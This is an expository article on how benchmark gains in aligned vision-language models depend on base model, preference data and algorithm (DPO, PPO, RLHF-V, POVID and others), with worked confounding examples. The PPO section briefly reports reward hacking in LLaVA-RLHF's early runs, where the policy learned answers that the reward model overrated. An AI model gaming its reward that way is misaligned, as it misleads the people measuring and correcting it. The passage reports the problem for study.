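# Attributing gains in aligned vision-language models to the base model, the data or the training method

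## What changes when a vision-language model is aligned

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Alignment, the last stage of building one, trains the model to answer in ways people prefer, such as mentioning only what an image shows. It starts from a checkpoint called the base model. The result depends on the base model, the data that show what people prefer, and the method used to train the model on those data. Researchers report the result as a benchmark score, and they often change two or three of these factors between one score and the next.

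### The model before alignment

Most open VLMs have a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a simple example of this design. Its vision encoder, CLIP, turns an image into a grid of vectors, roughly one for each small patch. The connector, a single matrix, converts each vector to the size of the language model's word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model. The language model, Vicuna, then processes the converted vectors and the question as one sequence and generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), the later LLaVA 1.5 turns one image into 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and its connector expands each vector to 5,120 numbers.

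The language model receives a picture as a few hundred extra "words" in its context, but nothing in this design forces it to rely on them. It learned from text alone before the encoder was added, and it can fall back on which things usually appear together, such as a table and chairs or a motorcycle and a rider. This is one source of hallucination, in which an answer states something the image does not support.

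The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) lists the four usual training steps: pretraining the vision encoder, fitting the connector to an already trained language model, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of all the parts, and reinforcement learning. SFT trains a model to reproduce given answers. Many papers call the connector step "vision-language alignment", but it is unrelated to the preference training that comes later.

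LLaVA's developers first trained only the connector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the connector and language model together on 158,000 instruction examples. They kept the vision encoder frozen throughout. GPT-4 wrote the instruction examples from captions and the coordinates of labelled objects, without seeing the images. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* that this procedure sometimes yields answers that do not match the picture, so some of the errors that alignment later removes may come from the base model's training data.

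Base models differ a great deal. For LLaVA 1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, replaced the matrix with a two-layer network, raised the image resolution and used 665,000 instruction examples, many from academic question-answering datasets. LLaVA 1.6, also known as LLaVA-NeXT, improved the data mixture further by adding more visual reasoning and more text to read inside images, according to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024). The Qwen models are trained at a much larger scale. Qwen2.5-VL has the same three parts, but its developers unfroze all of them for the second training stage, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training its successor's connector alone on 67 billion tokens and then the whole model on about 2.1 trillion, before post-training with SFT, distillation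 from stronger models and reinforcement learning.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* that Qwen2.5-VL's training included a round of preference optimization. A researcher who uses such a checkpoint as the "base" model is therefore aligning a model that its makers have already aligned.

### One preference pair

An item of preference data usually consists of an image, a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Sun and colleagues give an example that illustrates this, though they use it to compare models, not for training. The image shows a motorcycle parked by a road with nobody on it.

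| Part of the pair | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | What is the gender of the person riding the motorcycle in the image? |
| Chosen answer | No one is riding the motorcycle in the image. |
| Rejected answer | The person riding the motorcycle in the image is a woman. |

The question assumes there is a rider, and the rejected answer (LLaVA's actual output) accepts that assumption. The pair only marks one whole answer as better than the other, without identifying which words are at fault or why.

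Sun and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from their own fine-tuned model and asked crowdworkers to pick the one with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if neither contained any. They collected 10,000 comparisons for their training set, at a cost of about $3,000. Other teams rank answers with GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that takes images, or create pairs by correcting a bad answer or corrupting a good one.

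### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on such pairs without a separate model to score answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised it for text. Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, use the same loss for VLMs and simply let the input $x$ hold the image together with the prompt. With $y^+$ for the chosen answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one, the loss is

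$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{D} \log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h(y^+) - h(y^-)\big]\Big), \qquad \text{where} \quad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}
$$

- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, which this literature calls the policy, and $\theta$ stands for its weights. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives to the whole answer $y$, the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
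- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen model from which the loss measures every change. Normally it is a copy of the base model.
- $h(y)$ measures how much more probable an answer has become relative to the reference. It is zero if nothing has changed and negative if the answer has become less probable.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
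- $D$ is the preference dataset and $N$ the number of pairs in it, so the loss is an average over all pairs.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that the researcher sets. It controls how strongly the loss holds the model to the reference.

At the first step the model equals its reference, so $h$ is zero for both answers, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss with $\beta = 0.1$ falls to 0.63, and the pair still pushes the model nearly as strongly as it did at the start. With $\beta = 1$ the same change lowers the loss to 0.22, and the push is much weaker. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from the reference.

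The loss has this form because of an older objective, which asks for the policy that earns the highest reward $r$ after a charge of $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie). Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to that problem:

$$
\log \pi^*(y\mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)
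$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy, and $Z(x)$ makes its probabilities sum to one. $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible answer. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of choices between two options, makes the probability of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between the two rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels, leaving the expression inside the DPO loss, which uses the model's own log-ratios as the reward.

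Each training step pushes up the probability of the chosen answer and pushes down that of the rejected one, giving most weight to pairs the model still ranks wrongly. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less probable, if the rejected answer's probability drops faster. Yu and colleagues describe a variant, mDPO, that adds a term to prevent this.

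All three ingredients appear in the formula. The base model supplies the starting weights and normally $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as well. $D$ is the preference data, and the expression itself, with its $\beta$, is the method. But the three do not act independently. In Rafailov and colleagues' derivation of the procedure, the reference policy generates the answers in $D$. Amirloo and colleagues observe that most multimodal preference datasets come from other models, so the same dataset can be close to one base model's usual outputs and far from another's.

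### PPO, and the difference between online and offline training

The older route to the same objective is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). It begins with a reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned VLM that outputs one number in place of text, and trains that copy to score $y^+$ above $y^-$ by minimising $-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)$. The policy then writes fresh answers to a set of images and prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy departs from its starting point:

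$$
r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)
$$

Without a constraint like this, the policy can learn to give answers that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking. Sun and colleagues encountered this in early runs while building LLaVA-RLHF, the first VLM trained this way, because their reward model sometimes missed hallucinations. They then gave the reward model human-written image captions to check answers against. They also added a length penalty, because their RLHF models had become wordier and longer answers tended to contain more false statements.

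PPO is an online method, since the policy generates its own training answers as it learns. Ordinary DPO is offline, because it uses preference pairs that were collected beforehand and stay fixed as the model changes. Researchers can also run DPO online. Amirloo and colleagues, for example, had LLaVA 1.6-7B produce new answers during training and a larger model, LLaVA 1.6-34B, rank them into pairs for the DPO loss. Comparing PPO with ordinary DPO therefore changes both the algorithm and the source of the answers. Online training also makes the effects of the data and the model harder to separate, because the model generates part of its own training data.

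### What the benchmarks score

Six benchmarks recur in this research. Four of them target hallucination.

POPE asks yes/no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?". Li, Du and colleagues built it from 500 images, with six questions per image, in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). Half the questions are about objects in the image and half are about absent ones. They chose the absent objects at random, by general frequency, or by how often they appear alongside the objects in the image. The main score is F1, which combines precision and recall on the "yes" answers; higher is better. A model that always answers "yes" scores about 67.

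MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 open-ended questions, each about one image. GPT-4 rates each answer by comparing it with a reference answer and a list of objects in the image, and higher ratings are better. Some papers report the hallucination rate on the same questions, which is the share of answers that contain an unsupported statement, so lower is better.

Object HalBench has the model describe images at length and compares the objects in the description with annotations of what each image contains. Its scores are the two forms of CHAIR, an older captioning metric:

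$$
\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad
\text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}
$$

If a caption names five objects and one of them is not in the image, its $\text{CHAIR}_I$ is 20 per cent, and the whole caption counts as a failure in $\text{CHAIR}_S$. Lower is better for both. Because a model can lower both scores by naming fewer objects, Amirloo and colleagues instead report object recall, the share of the objects in the image that the caption names. Higher recall is better.

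AMBER combines the two approaches, using free descriptions and yes/no questions about the same annotated images. For the descriptions, it reports CHAIR and the share of responses with a hallucination, where lower is better, and coverage of the objects present, where higher is better. For the questions, it reports accuracy and F1, where higher is better.

The remaining two benchmarks measure general quality, and higher scores are better on both. LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild has 60 questions on 24 images, including memes, paintings and sketches. GPT-4 reads a detailed description of each image, then grades the model's answer and a reference answer written by text-only GPT-4, each on a scale of 1 to 10. The benchmark score is the model's total as a percentage of the reference's total. MM-Vet tests knowledge and visual reasoning, which preference data seldom target, so Amirloo and colleagues use it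 mostly to check that alignment has not damaged them.

Benchmark scores can also change for reasons other than alignment. On the hardest POPE questions, the original LLaVA-7B scores 70.1 and LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 84.2, according to Liu and colleagues' LLaVA 1.5 paper, although neither model had any preference training. LLaVA-RLHF's gains are harder to attribute. On LLaVA-Bench, Sun and colleagues report 81.0 for the 7B LLaVA, 86.3 for a version with a richer supervised mixture but no reinforcement learning, and 94.1 for the 7B LLaVA-RLHF. About five of the thirteen points therefore came before alignment started. In the 13B version, the same intermediate step accounts for 0.3 of the 10.7 points gained. The remaining gains came with a package of 10,000 human comparisons, PPO, captions for the reward model and a length penalty. The 7B model was also trained with a larger, 13B reward model. These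 scores alone don't show how much each ingredient contributed.

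## Why a difference between two published systems has no single cause

LLaVA-RLHF changed several things at once, and so did the aligned VLMs that three more teams published in the next five months. Each team chose its own base model, collected its own data and adjusted the algorithm to suit. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to correct the false parts of a model's answers. In *Silkie*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4V rate answers from a pool of models and called the resulting dataset VLFeedback. POVID, from *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (2024), learns from existing answers paired with deliberately damaged copies. All four systems are now outdated, but later papers kept using them as baselines.

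### Four early systems

| System | Base model | Preference data | Who judged | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | LLaVA-SFT+, the team's own fine-tuned LLaVA (7B or 13B) | 10,000 pairs of answers from LLaVA-SFT+ | Crowdworkers, by choosing the better answer | PPO with a 13B reward model |
| RLHF-V | Muffin | 1,400 answers from Muffin, each with a corrected version | Human annotators, by rewriting false segments | Dense DPO |
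| Silkie | Qwen-VL-Chat (7B) | 80,000 prompts, each with answers from four of 12 models | GPT-4V, by rating | DPO |
| POVID | LLaVA 1.5 | 17,000 answers from LLaVA's instruction data, each with a corrupted copy | Nobody ranked answers; GPT-4V wrote the errors | DPO with an added noisy-image term |

No two of these systems share a base model or a dataset. Amirloo and colleagues compiled much of this information in 2024 and concluded that it can be hard to attribute the reported improvements to any one choice.

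The table makes the systems look more comparable than they are, because the dataset sizes are counts of different things. Sun and colleagues used LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 comparisons only to train the reward model, then ran PPO on prompts from another 50,000 conversations and 22,000 short questions. Silkie's 80,000 is the number of prompts, each with four rated answers. Four answers yield up to six pairs, so DPO could have used as many as 480,000 comparisons, minus the ties that Li, Xie and colleagues discarded. RLHF-V's public dataset has since grown from 1,400 examples to 5,700, according to Amirloo and colleagues, so "RLHF-V data" can refer to either version.

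The systems are also not independent of one another. Silkie's pool of 12 models included both sizes of LLaVA-RLHF, so some of the answers used to train Silkie came from another aligned system.

Nor is the line between data and algorithm always clear. In POVID, the model also writes rejected answers during training while it looks at a noisy version of the image, and these enter the loss as an extra term. One reader could call them data and another could call them part of the algorithm. RLHF-V ties the two together more tightly. Its dense DPO replaces the log-probability of an answer in the DPO loss with a weighted average over the answer's tokens:

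$$
\log \pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i \in y_u}\log p(y_i\mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c}\log p(y_i\mid x, y_{<i})\Big], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma\,|y_c|
$$

Here $y_u$ holds the tokens that the annotator left unchanged, $y_c$ holds those in the corrected segments, and $\gamma$ is greater than 1, so the corrected segments count for more. The formula only works if someone has marked which segments changed. Two answers from different models, like those in Silkie's data, differ almost everywhere. If every token counts as changed, $y_u$ is empty, $\gamma$ cancels, and the formula reduces to DPO with an average over tokens instead of a sum. Dense DPO's extra weight on corrected segments therefore only has an effect with data like RLHF-V's.

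Yu, Yao and colleagues also made two changes besides their preference data and dense DPO. They fine-tuned the model on VQAv2, a dataset of questions about images with human answers. They also stopped cropping training images at random, because a crop can remove an object that the text mentions. They report that the VQAv2 step alone reduces hallucination significantly.

This matters for the claim in their abstract that RLHF-V, with 1,400 examples, outperforms LLaVA-RLHF with 10,000. The claim suggests that corrections teach a model more efficiently than rankings do. Their own results for Object HalBench and MMHal-Bench give the share of answers with a hallucination, which human annotators judged in the case of MMHal-Bench:

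| Model | Preference training | Object HalBench (%) | MMHal-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | 63.0 | 70.8 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | Yes | 38.1 | 65.6 |
| Muffin | None | 50.5 | 68.8 |
| RLHF-V | Yes | 12.2 | 52.1 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | None | 46.3 | 52.1 |

RLHF-V beats LLaVA-RLHF by 25.9 points on Object HalBench, but its base model, Muffin, was already 12.5 points better than LLaVA before any preference training. Subtracting those 12.5 points would not correct for the difference in base models, because LLaVA-RLHF started from LLaVA-SFT+, which Yu, Yao and colleagues did not test. On MMHal-Bench, LLaVA 1.5 equals RLHF-V without any preference training, so on that benchmark a newer base model helped as much as applying all of RLHF-V to Muffin. Muffin's drop from 50.5 to 12.2 on Object HalBench is still good evidence that the RLHF-V package works on Muffin, but it is weak evidence that corrections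 are better than rankings.

### A score that depends on three factors

Let $Y(b,d,a)$ be the benchmark score of a model built from base model $b$, preference data $d$ and algorithm $a$, with the test held fixed. Suppose each factor has an old setting, 0, and a new one, 1. There are then eight possible systems, from the all-old one, which scores $Y(0,0,0)$, to the all-new one, which scores $Y(1,1,1)$. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

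| Base model | Data | Score with old algorithm | Score with new algorithm | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 60 | 61 | 1 |
| New | Old | 66 | 67 | 1 |
| Old | New | 63 | 67 | 4 |
| New | New | 70 | 72 | 2 |

The last column shows that the effect of the algorithm depends on the data and the base model. With the old data, it is 1 point on either base model. With the new data, it is 4 points on the old base model and 2 on the new one.

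The main effect of a factor is the average change in score from switching it, taken over all the settings of the other factors. For the algorithm this is

$$
M_a = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{b,d}\big[Y(b,d,1) - Y(b,d,0)\big] = \frac{1+1+4+2}{4} = 2
$$

The same calculation gives 6 points for the base model and 4.5 for the data.

An interaction is the amount by which one factor's effect depends on the setting of another. For the data and the algorithm, on a given base model $b$, it is

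$$
I_{da}(b) = \big[Y(b,1,1) - Y(b,1,0)\big] - \big[Y(b,0,1) - Y(b,0,0)\big]
$$

On the old base model, the interaction is $4 - 1 = 3$. The new algorithm gains three points more from the new data than from the old, perhaps because it uses corrections that the old data lack. On the new base model, the interaction is only $2 - 1 = 1$, so its size depends on the base model.

Now suppose that a research team trains only the first and last of the eight systems. It publishes 60 for the old system and 72 for its own, and credits its new algorithm with the 12-point gain. The three factors are confounded: they changed together, so their effects cannot be told apart. Even if there were no interactions at all, the published scores would give a single equation,

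$$
\text{effect of base} + \text{effect of data} + \text{effect of algorithm} = 12
$$

with three unknowns. The algorithm could account for all 12 points or for none. It could even be harmful, costing 2 points while the base model adds 8 and the data add 6. With interactions there are more unknowns still, and the two scores remain the same.

A more careful team might publish intermediate steps, switching the factors one after another. Its answer then depends on the order:

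| Order of changes | Scores along the way | Credit to base | Credit to data | Credit to algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, data, algorithm | 60, 66, 70, 72 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Base, algorithm, data | 60, 66, 67, 72 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Data, base, algorithm | 60, 63, 70, 72 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Data, algorithm, base | 60, 63, 67, 72 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Algorithm, base, data | 60, 61, 67, 72 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Algorithm, data, base | 60, 61, 67, 72 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

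Every row adds up to 12 and correctly describes the steps it records. A team that wants its algorithm to look important can introduce it just after the new data and report a gain of 4 points. Another team with the same eight models could introduce it first and report a gain of 1 point, and both teams would have reported their scores accurately.

Testing each change alone against the old system leaves part of the 12-point gain unattributed. The new base model adds 6 points by itself, the new data add 3 and the new algorithm adds 1, for a total of 10. The other 2 points appear only when the changes are made together, so they belong to no single factor. Shapley values divide the 12 points in one definite way by averaging each change's contribution over all six orders in which the changes can be made, but calculating them requires scores for all eight combinations of old and new components.

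Equal scores can also mislead. One team might combine the new base model with the old data and the new algorithm, while another combines the old base model with the new data and the new algorithm, and both might report 67. This would not show that the two teams' contributions are interchangeable, because a third team could combine the new base model with the new data and reach 72.

Real comparisons are more complicated than this example because "data" covers the images, the prompts, the source of the answers, the judge and the number of pairs, and each could be a separate factor. The dense DPO formula also shows that some combinations of algorithm and data have no clear meaning. For example, nobody can apply RLHF-V's algorithm to Silkie's data without first deciding what counts as a corrected segment.

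### What a shared base model settles

The obvious first step is to compare systems that all start from the same checkpoint. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, with a large comparison based mainly on LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B. They were testing OPA-DPO, their method for making corrected answers more probable under the model before DPO begins. When the developers of a competing system had released a checkpoint, Yang, Luo and colleagues ran it themselves. They used greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token, to avoid random variation.

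The retested 7B models had the following hallucination rates on AMBER's 1,004 image descriptions. The accounts of HA-DPO and RLAIF-V also draw on the 2025 survey by Yu, Zhang and colleagues.

| Model | Hallucination rate (%) | Difference from LLaVA-1.5-7B | Preference data | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.7 | | | |
| POVID | 34.3 | −0.4 | 17,000 answers with corrupted copies | DPO with a noisy-image term |
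| HA-DPO | 35.6 | +0.9 | 6,000 examples, from model descriptions that GPT-4 checked and rewrote | DPO with a supervised term |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 46.6 | +11.9 | 10,000 human comparisons | PPO |
| RLAIF-V | 16.2 | −18.5 | 16,000 examples of the model's own answers, scored by LLaVA-NeXT | DPO, repeated over several rounds |

If RLAIF-V and POVID both started from LLaVA-1.5-7B, they had the same vision encoder, language model and earlier training, and could also have used the same reference policy at the start of DPO. A stronger starting point then could not explain why the share of descriptions with hallucinations is 18.1 percentage points lower for RLAIF-V than for POVID. That would make this comparison more informative than one between RLHF-V and LLaVA-RLHF.

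The data and the algorithm still both differ, though. In the notation above, the comparison fixes $b$ and compares $Y(b, d_1, a_1)$ with $Y(b, d_2, a_2)$. In the invented example, changing both the data and the algorithm on the old base model raises the score from 60 to 67, and the algorithm's share of those 7 points is either 1 or 4, depending on which is changed first.

Yang and colleagues nevertheless attribute RLAIF-V's lead to its on-policy data, meaning answers that the model being trained would produce with appreciable probability. They call the differences in datasets and training parameters minor. POVID's errors, by contrast, come from GPT-4V, and HA-DPO's preferred answers contain GPT-4's revisions. The explanation is plausible, but RLAIF-V also differs from POVID in its judge, its prompts and its repeated rounds of training, and it has more than twice as much data as HA-DPO. This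 comparison can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of on-policy data. Yang and colleagues' ablation, which removes one step of their method, bears on the question more directly and belongs with the evidence on data that depend on the model.

The small differences for POVID and HA-DPO do not mean that the two methods have no effect on LLaVA-1.5. On Object HalBench, the same POVID checkpoint lowers the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object from 55.7 to 50.7 per cent, and HA-DPO lowers it to 54.0.

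### Whether the base model was really the same

The label "LLaVA-1.5-7B" is wrong for LLaVA-RLHF, although all of this assumes that it is right for every model. Sun and colleagues built their 7B model from the language model Vicuna-v1.5, a vision encoder that took images of 256 by 256 pixels, and the original LLaVA's connector. LLaVA-1.5-7B takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and has its own connector and instruction data. The "v1.5" in the names of the released LLaVA-RLHF checkpoints probably refers to Vicuna, which may explain why Amirloo and colleagues also describe LLaVA-RLHF as an aligned LLaVA 1.5.

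The 11.9-point rise therefore does not show that PPO made a model hallucinate more. Measuring PPO's effect would require a comparison with LLaVA-SFT+, which Yang and colleagues did not include. The 13B results are consistent with the idea that the base model may explain part of the difference. Sun and colleagues' 13B model takes images at the same resolution as LLaVA-1.5-13B and has a lower hallucination rate on Object HalBench, 44.7 per cent against 51.0. The 7B LLaVA-RLHF has a higher rate than its supposed base, 58.0 per cent against 55.7. The two sizes differ in more than resolution, so this evidence is only suggestive.

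The dataset size listed for LLaVA-RLHF can also mislead. Yang and colleagues give it as 122,000 examples, which equals the sum of the three question-answering and captioning sets (83,000, 16,000 and 23,000) that Sun and colleagues added to supervised fine-tuning. Comparing that figure with the 4,800 examples listed for OPA-DPO therefore means comparing instruction data with preference data. Yang and colleagues also sampled OPA-DPO's examples from RLAIF-V's dataset and used its preferred answers as ground truth, so their model's lower AMBER rate (11.6 per cent, against 16.2 for RLAIF-V) rests partly on the RLAIF-V team's earlier work.

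Amirloo and colleagues independently give LLaVA 1.5 as the base model for POVID. The labels for HA-DPO and RLAIF-V are Yang and colleagues' own, so anyone basing an argument on those two rows should first confirm the starting checkpoint in the developers' release notes or configuration files. Such labels are easy to get wrong. Yang and colleagues list Silkie under a 34B version of Qwen-VL-Chat, in a row copied from another paper, but Li, Xie and colleagues trained the 7B version. Another copied row places a variant of RLHF-V under LLaVA-1.5-13B, although the system in the original paper started from Muffin.

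### Copying, re-evaluating and retraining

Yang and colleagues mark which results they measured and which they took from other papers. This matters because there are three ways to obtain another system's score for a comparison, and each holds different factors equal between the systems.

| Procedure | What the researchers do | What becomes equal | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Take the rival's score from a paper | Nothing beyond the name of the benchmark | The test, base model, data, algorithm and tuning |
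| Re-evaluation | Run the rival's released checkpoint through their own test | Prompts, decoding and scoring | Base model, data, algorithm and tuning |
| Retraining | Run the rival's training method again from a common base model and on common data | The test, base model and data | Tuning, faithfulness of the new code, and chance |

Re-evaluation is enough for someone choosing a model to use. If RLAIF-V's checkpoint hallucinates less than POVID's under the same test, that person doesn't need to know why. A researcher choosing a method for a new base model needs to know the cause, but even careful re-evaluation can't isolate the method's effect, because a checkpoint's score also depends on its original base model and data.

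Retraining a rival system can show why two systems differ, but it produces a system that the rival's developers never built. Their settings may suit their own data and fail on someone else's. Training every method on the same preference pairs can also remove what makes a method distinctive, as happens to dense DPO when the pairs contain no marked corrections.

Even when two systems differ in only one of these factors, that factor can vary in several ways. Li, Xie and colleagues compared DPO on their GPT-4V ratings with DPO on RLHF-V's human corrections and found that the GPT-4V data improved models more consistently. The two datasets also differ in size, in their prompts and in who wrote the answers, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4V is a better judge than people. Li, Xie and colleagues suggest that the wider coverage of their prompts may explain the difference.

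Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) make a more cautious comparison in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*. Their method, OPPO, trains a model to favour a correct answer more strongly when the image shows the evidence for it more clearly. They compare it with standard DPO and two variants that also use preferences over images, mDPO and CHiP, on each of three base models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B). They state that they re-evaluated all these rivals in one pipeline, with greedy decoding and the same judge model wherever a benchmark needs one. They list RLAIF-V and two other systems only for reference, writing that such systems "cannot be directly compared" because their base models, preference data and alignment methods differ.

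In Zou and colleagues' results, RLAIF-V averages a hallucination rate of 29.7 per cent over MMHal-Bench and AMBER, and OPPO on LLaVA-1.5 averages 33.5 per cent. By their rule, this difference doesn't show that RLAIF-V has the better method. The rule would also apply if OPPO had the lower rate.

"Re-evaluated" describes only the test, and does not establish that each rival trained on the same 8,000 examples as OPPO. Some of the rivals must have been new training runs, since mDPO dates from 2024 and Qwen2.5-VL from 2025. But the mDPO values for LLaVA-1.5 seem more likely to have been carried over from an earlier publication. The four AMBER values and two Object HalBench values match, to the decimal, those that Yang and colleagues had copied from mDPO's own paper a year earlier. A fresh run of the same checkpoint could reproduce them, because greedy decoding is nearly deterministic. However,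 Zou and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 without further training hallucinates in 40.4 per cent of AMBER descriptions, while Yang and colleagues report 34.7 per cent, which makes an exact match from a fresh run less likely.

The discrepancy between the baselines changes how much mDPO appears to reduce hallucination. Its hallucination rate on AMBER is 24.5 per cent in both papers, which is 10.2 points below Yang and colleagues' baseline and 15.9 points below Zou and colleagues'. More than a third of the 15.9-point reduction comes from the choice of baseline measurement rather than from the data or the algorithm.

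## How the base model changes the measured gain

The gain from alignment depends on the base model, even when the baseline is measured correctly. In the notation above, the gain is $Y(b,d,a) - Y_0(b)$, where $Y_0(b)$ is the score of base model $b$ before preference training. Both terms depend on $b$, so subtracting the baseline does not remove the base model's influence. Base models differ in how much room they leave for improvement, and the base model normally serves as the reference policy. Its earlier training may also have included the alignment prompts or some preference training.

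### Room for improvement

When training removes the same share of errors from two models, the model that started with fewer errors shows a smaller gain in percentage points. If training removes a fifth of a model's hallucinations, a rate of 50 per cent falls to 40, a gain of ten points, while a rate of 20 per cent falls to 16, a gain of four.

Benchmarks also have ceilings. Amirloo and colleagues found that most of their aligned versions of LLaVA 1.6-7B scored between 86 and 88 on POPE, even when they improved on other tests. They checked 100 answers that POPE marked wrong and judged the benchmark's own answer incorrect or disputable in about 20, so better vision would not raise a model's score on those questions.

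LLaVA-Bench has a less strict upper limit, because a model can outscore the reference answers. *VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 101.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before any further training. On POPE, the same model scores 86.3 and LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 85.9, although their MM-Vet scores are 71.0 and 30.9. Because POPE barely separates these two base models, it is unlikely to show a modest effect of alignment on either.

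### The base model as reference policy

DPO rewards a change from the reference, whatever the reference already prefers. Let $\Delta = \log \pi(y^+\mid x) - \log \pi(y^-\mid x)$ measure how strongly a model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one. The loss for one pair is then

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)
$$

Suppose a weak base model has $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = -1$, so it gives the rejected answer 2.7 times the probability of the chosen one. A strong base model has $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = 4$ and already favours the chosen answer by 55 to 1. Training raises $\Delta$ by 2 in both models, which lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.60 when $\beta = 0.1$. The weak model now favours the chosen answer by 2.7 to 1, a change that a benchmark can detect. The strong model now favours it by about 400 to 1, but this increase will rarely change what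 it answers.

The loss updates the strong model as much as the weak one for almost no benefit, and those updates can disturb abilities unrelated to the training pair. This is one way a dataset that helps a weak model could harm a strong one.

### Prompts and answers from earlier training

POVID's chosen answers come from LLaVA's own instruction data, so a LLaVA model has already learned to reproduce them. These answers may be new to a model from another family.

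Amirloo and colleagues compared familiar and varied prompts on LLaVA 1.6-7B. They built two sets of 5,000 preference pairs, using GPT-4 to corrupt the rejected answers. One set used varied prompts from nine datasets, and the other used only prompts from the model's supervised fine-tuning. The familiar prompts gave a higher POPE score (87.63 against 85.59) and almost the same LLaVA-Bench score, but a lower score (2.96 against 3.33) on MMHal-Bench-V, the researchers' variant of MMHal-Bench in which the judge, GPT-4o, is also given the image. Amirloo and colleagues concluded that new prompts bring no substantial benefit. The two sets also differed in variety, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity, but it gives no sign that familiar prompts harm training.

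### Preference training inside released checkpoints

Researchers often treat a released "instruct" or "chat" checkpoint as unaligned, even when its makers have already used preference optimization, as with Qwen2.5-VL. A gain measured on such a checkpoint is the effect of a second round of alignment, after a first round whose details are unknown. The first round may have removed the easiest errors, which would make the second look less effective. The first round also changes the reference policy, so DPO penalises departures from a model that is already aligned.

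Preference training already in the base model especially affects comparisons between old and new base models. If a method helps LLaVA 1.5, which had no such training, more than Qwen2.5-VL, the cause could be Qwen's stronger vision, its larger training set or its earlier preference training. Separating these would require a Qwen checkpoint from just before the preference training.

### The MM-Vet reversal

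On MM-Vet, the apparent effect of preference data changed sign between two versions of LLaVA. POVID's developers trained LLaVA 1.5 on several preference datasets and, by Amirloo and colleagues' account, found that all of them raised its MM-Vet score. Amirloo and colleagues then applied plain DPO to LLaVA 1.6-7B with three public datasets, both in full and cut to 5,000 examples:

| Preference data | MM-Vet, full dataset | MM-Vet, 5,000 examples |
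|---|---|---|
| None | 43.94 | 43.94 |
| VLFeedback (80,000) | 43.85 | 43.21 |
| POVID (17,000) | 40.60 | 43.39 |
| RLHF-V (5,700) | 37.16 | 39.72 |

No dataset beat the baseline. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that the data lack the specialised knowledge needed to improve the stronger model, and that VLFeedback did the least harm because its prompts are varied. Their experiment with familiar prompts fits the second explanation poorly, because the varied prompts lowered MM-Vet to 37.98, while the prompts from LLaVA's instruction data lowered it only to 41.47.

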